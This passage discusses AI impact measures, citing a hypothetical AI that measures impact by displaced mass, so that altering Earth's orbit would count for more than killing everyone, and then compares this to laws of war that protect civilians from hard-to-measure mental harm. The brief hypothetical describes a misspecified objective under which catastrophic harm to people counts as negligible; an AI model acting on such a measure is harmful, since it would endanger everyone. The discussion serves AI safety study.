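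Even with a broad measure of impact, somebody has to specify which changes matter to people. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that measures its impact by how much mass it displaces. If it slightly altered the Earth's orbit, the displacement over a billion years would be so large that killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

Some of those changes are very hard to put into numbers. Diamond and van Benthem argue that the laws of war already require the parties to a conflict to protect civilians from mental harm that can build up over many attacks. Casualty worksheets have no line for the fear of a child who hears bombs every night for a year. Commanders could limit such harm crudely, without measuring it, by capping the number of strikes near where people live.
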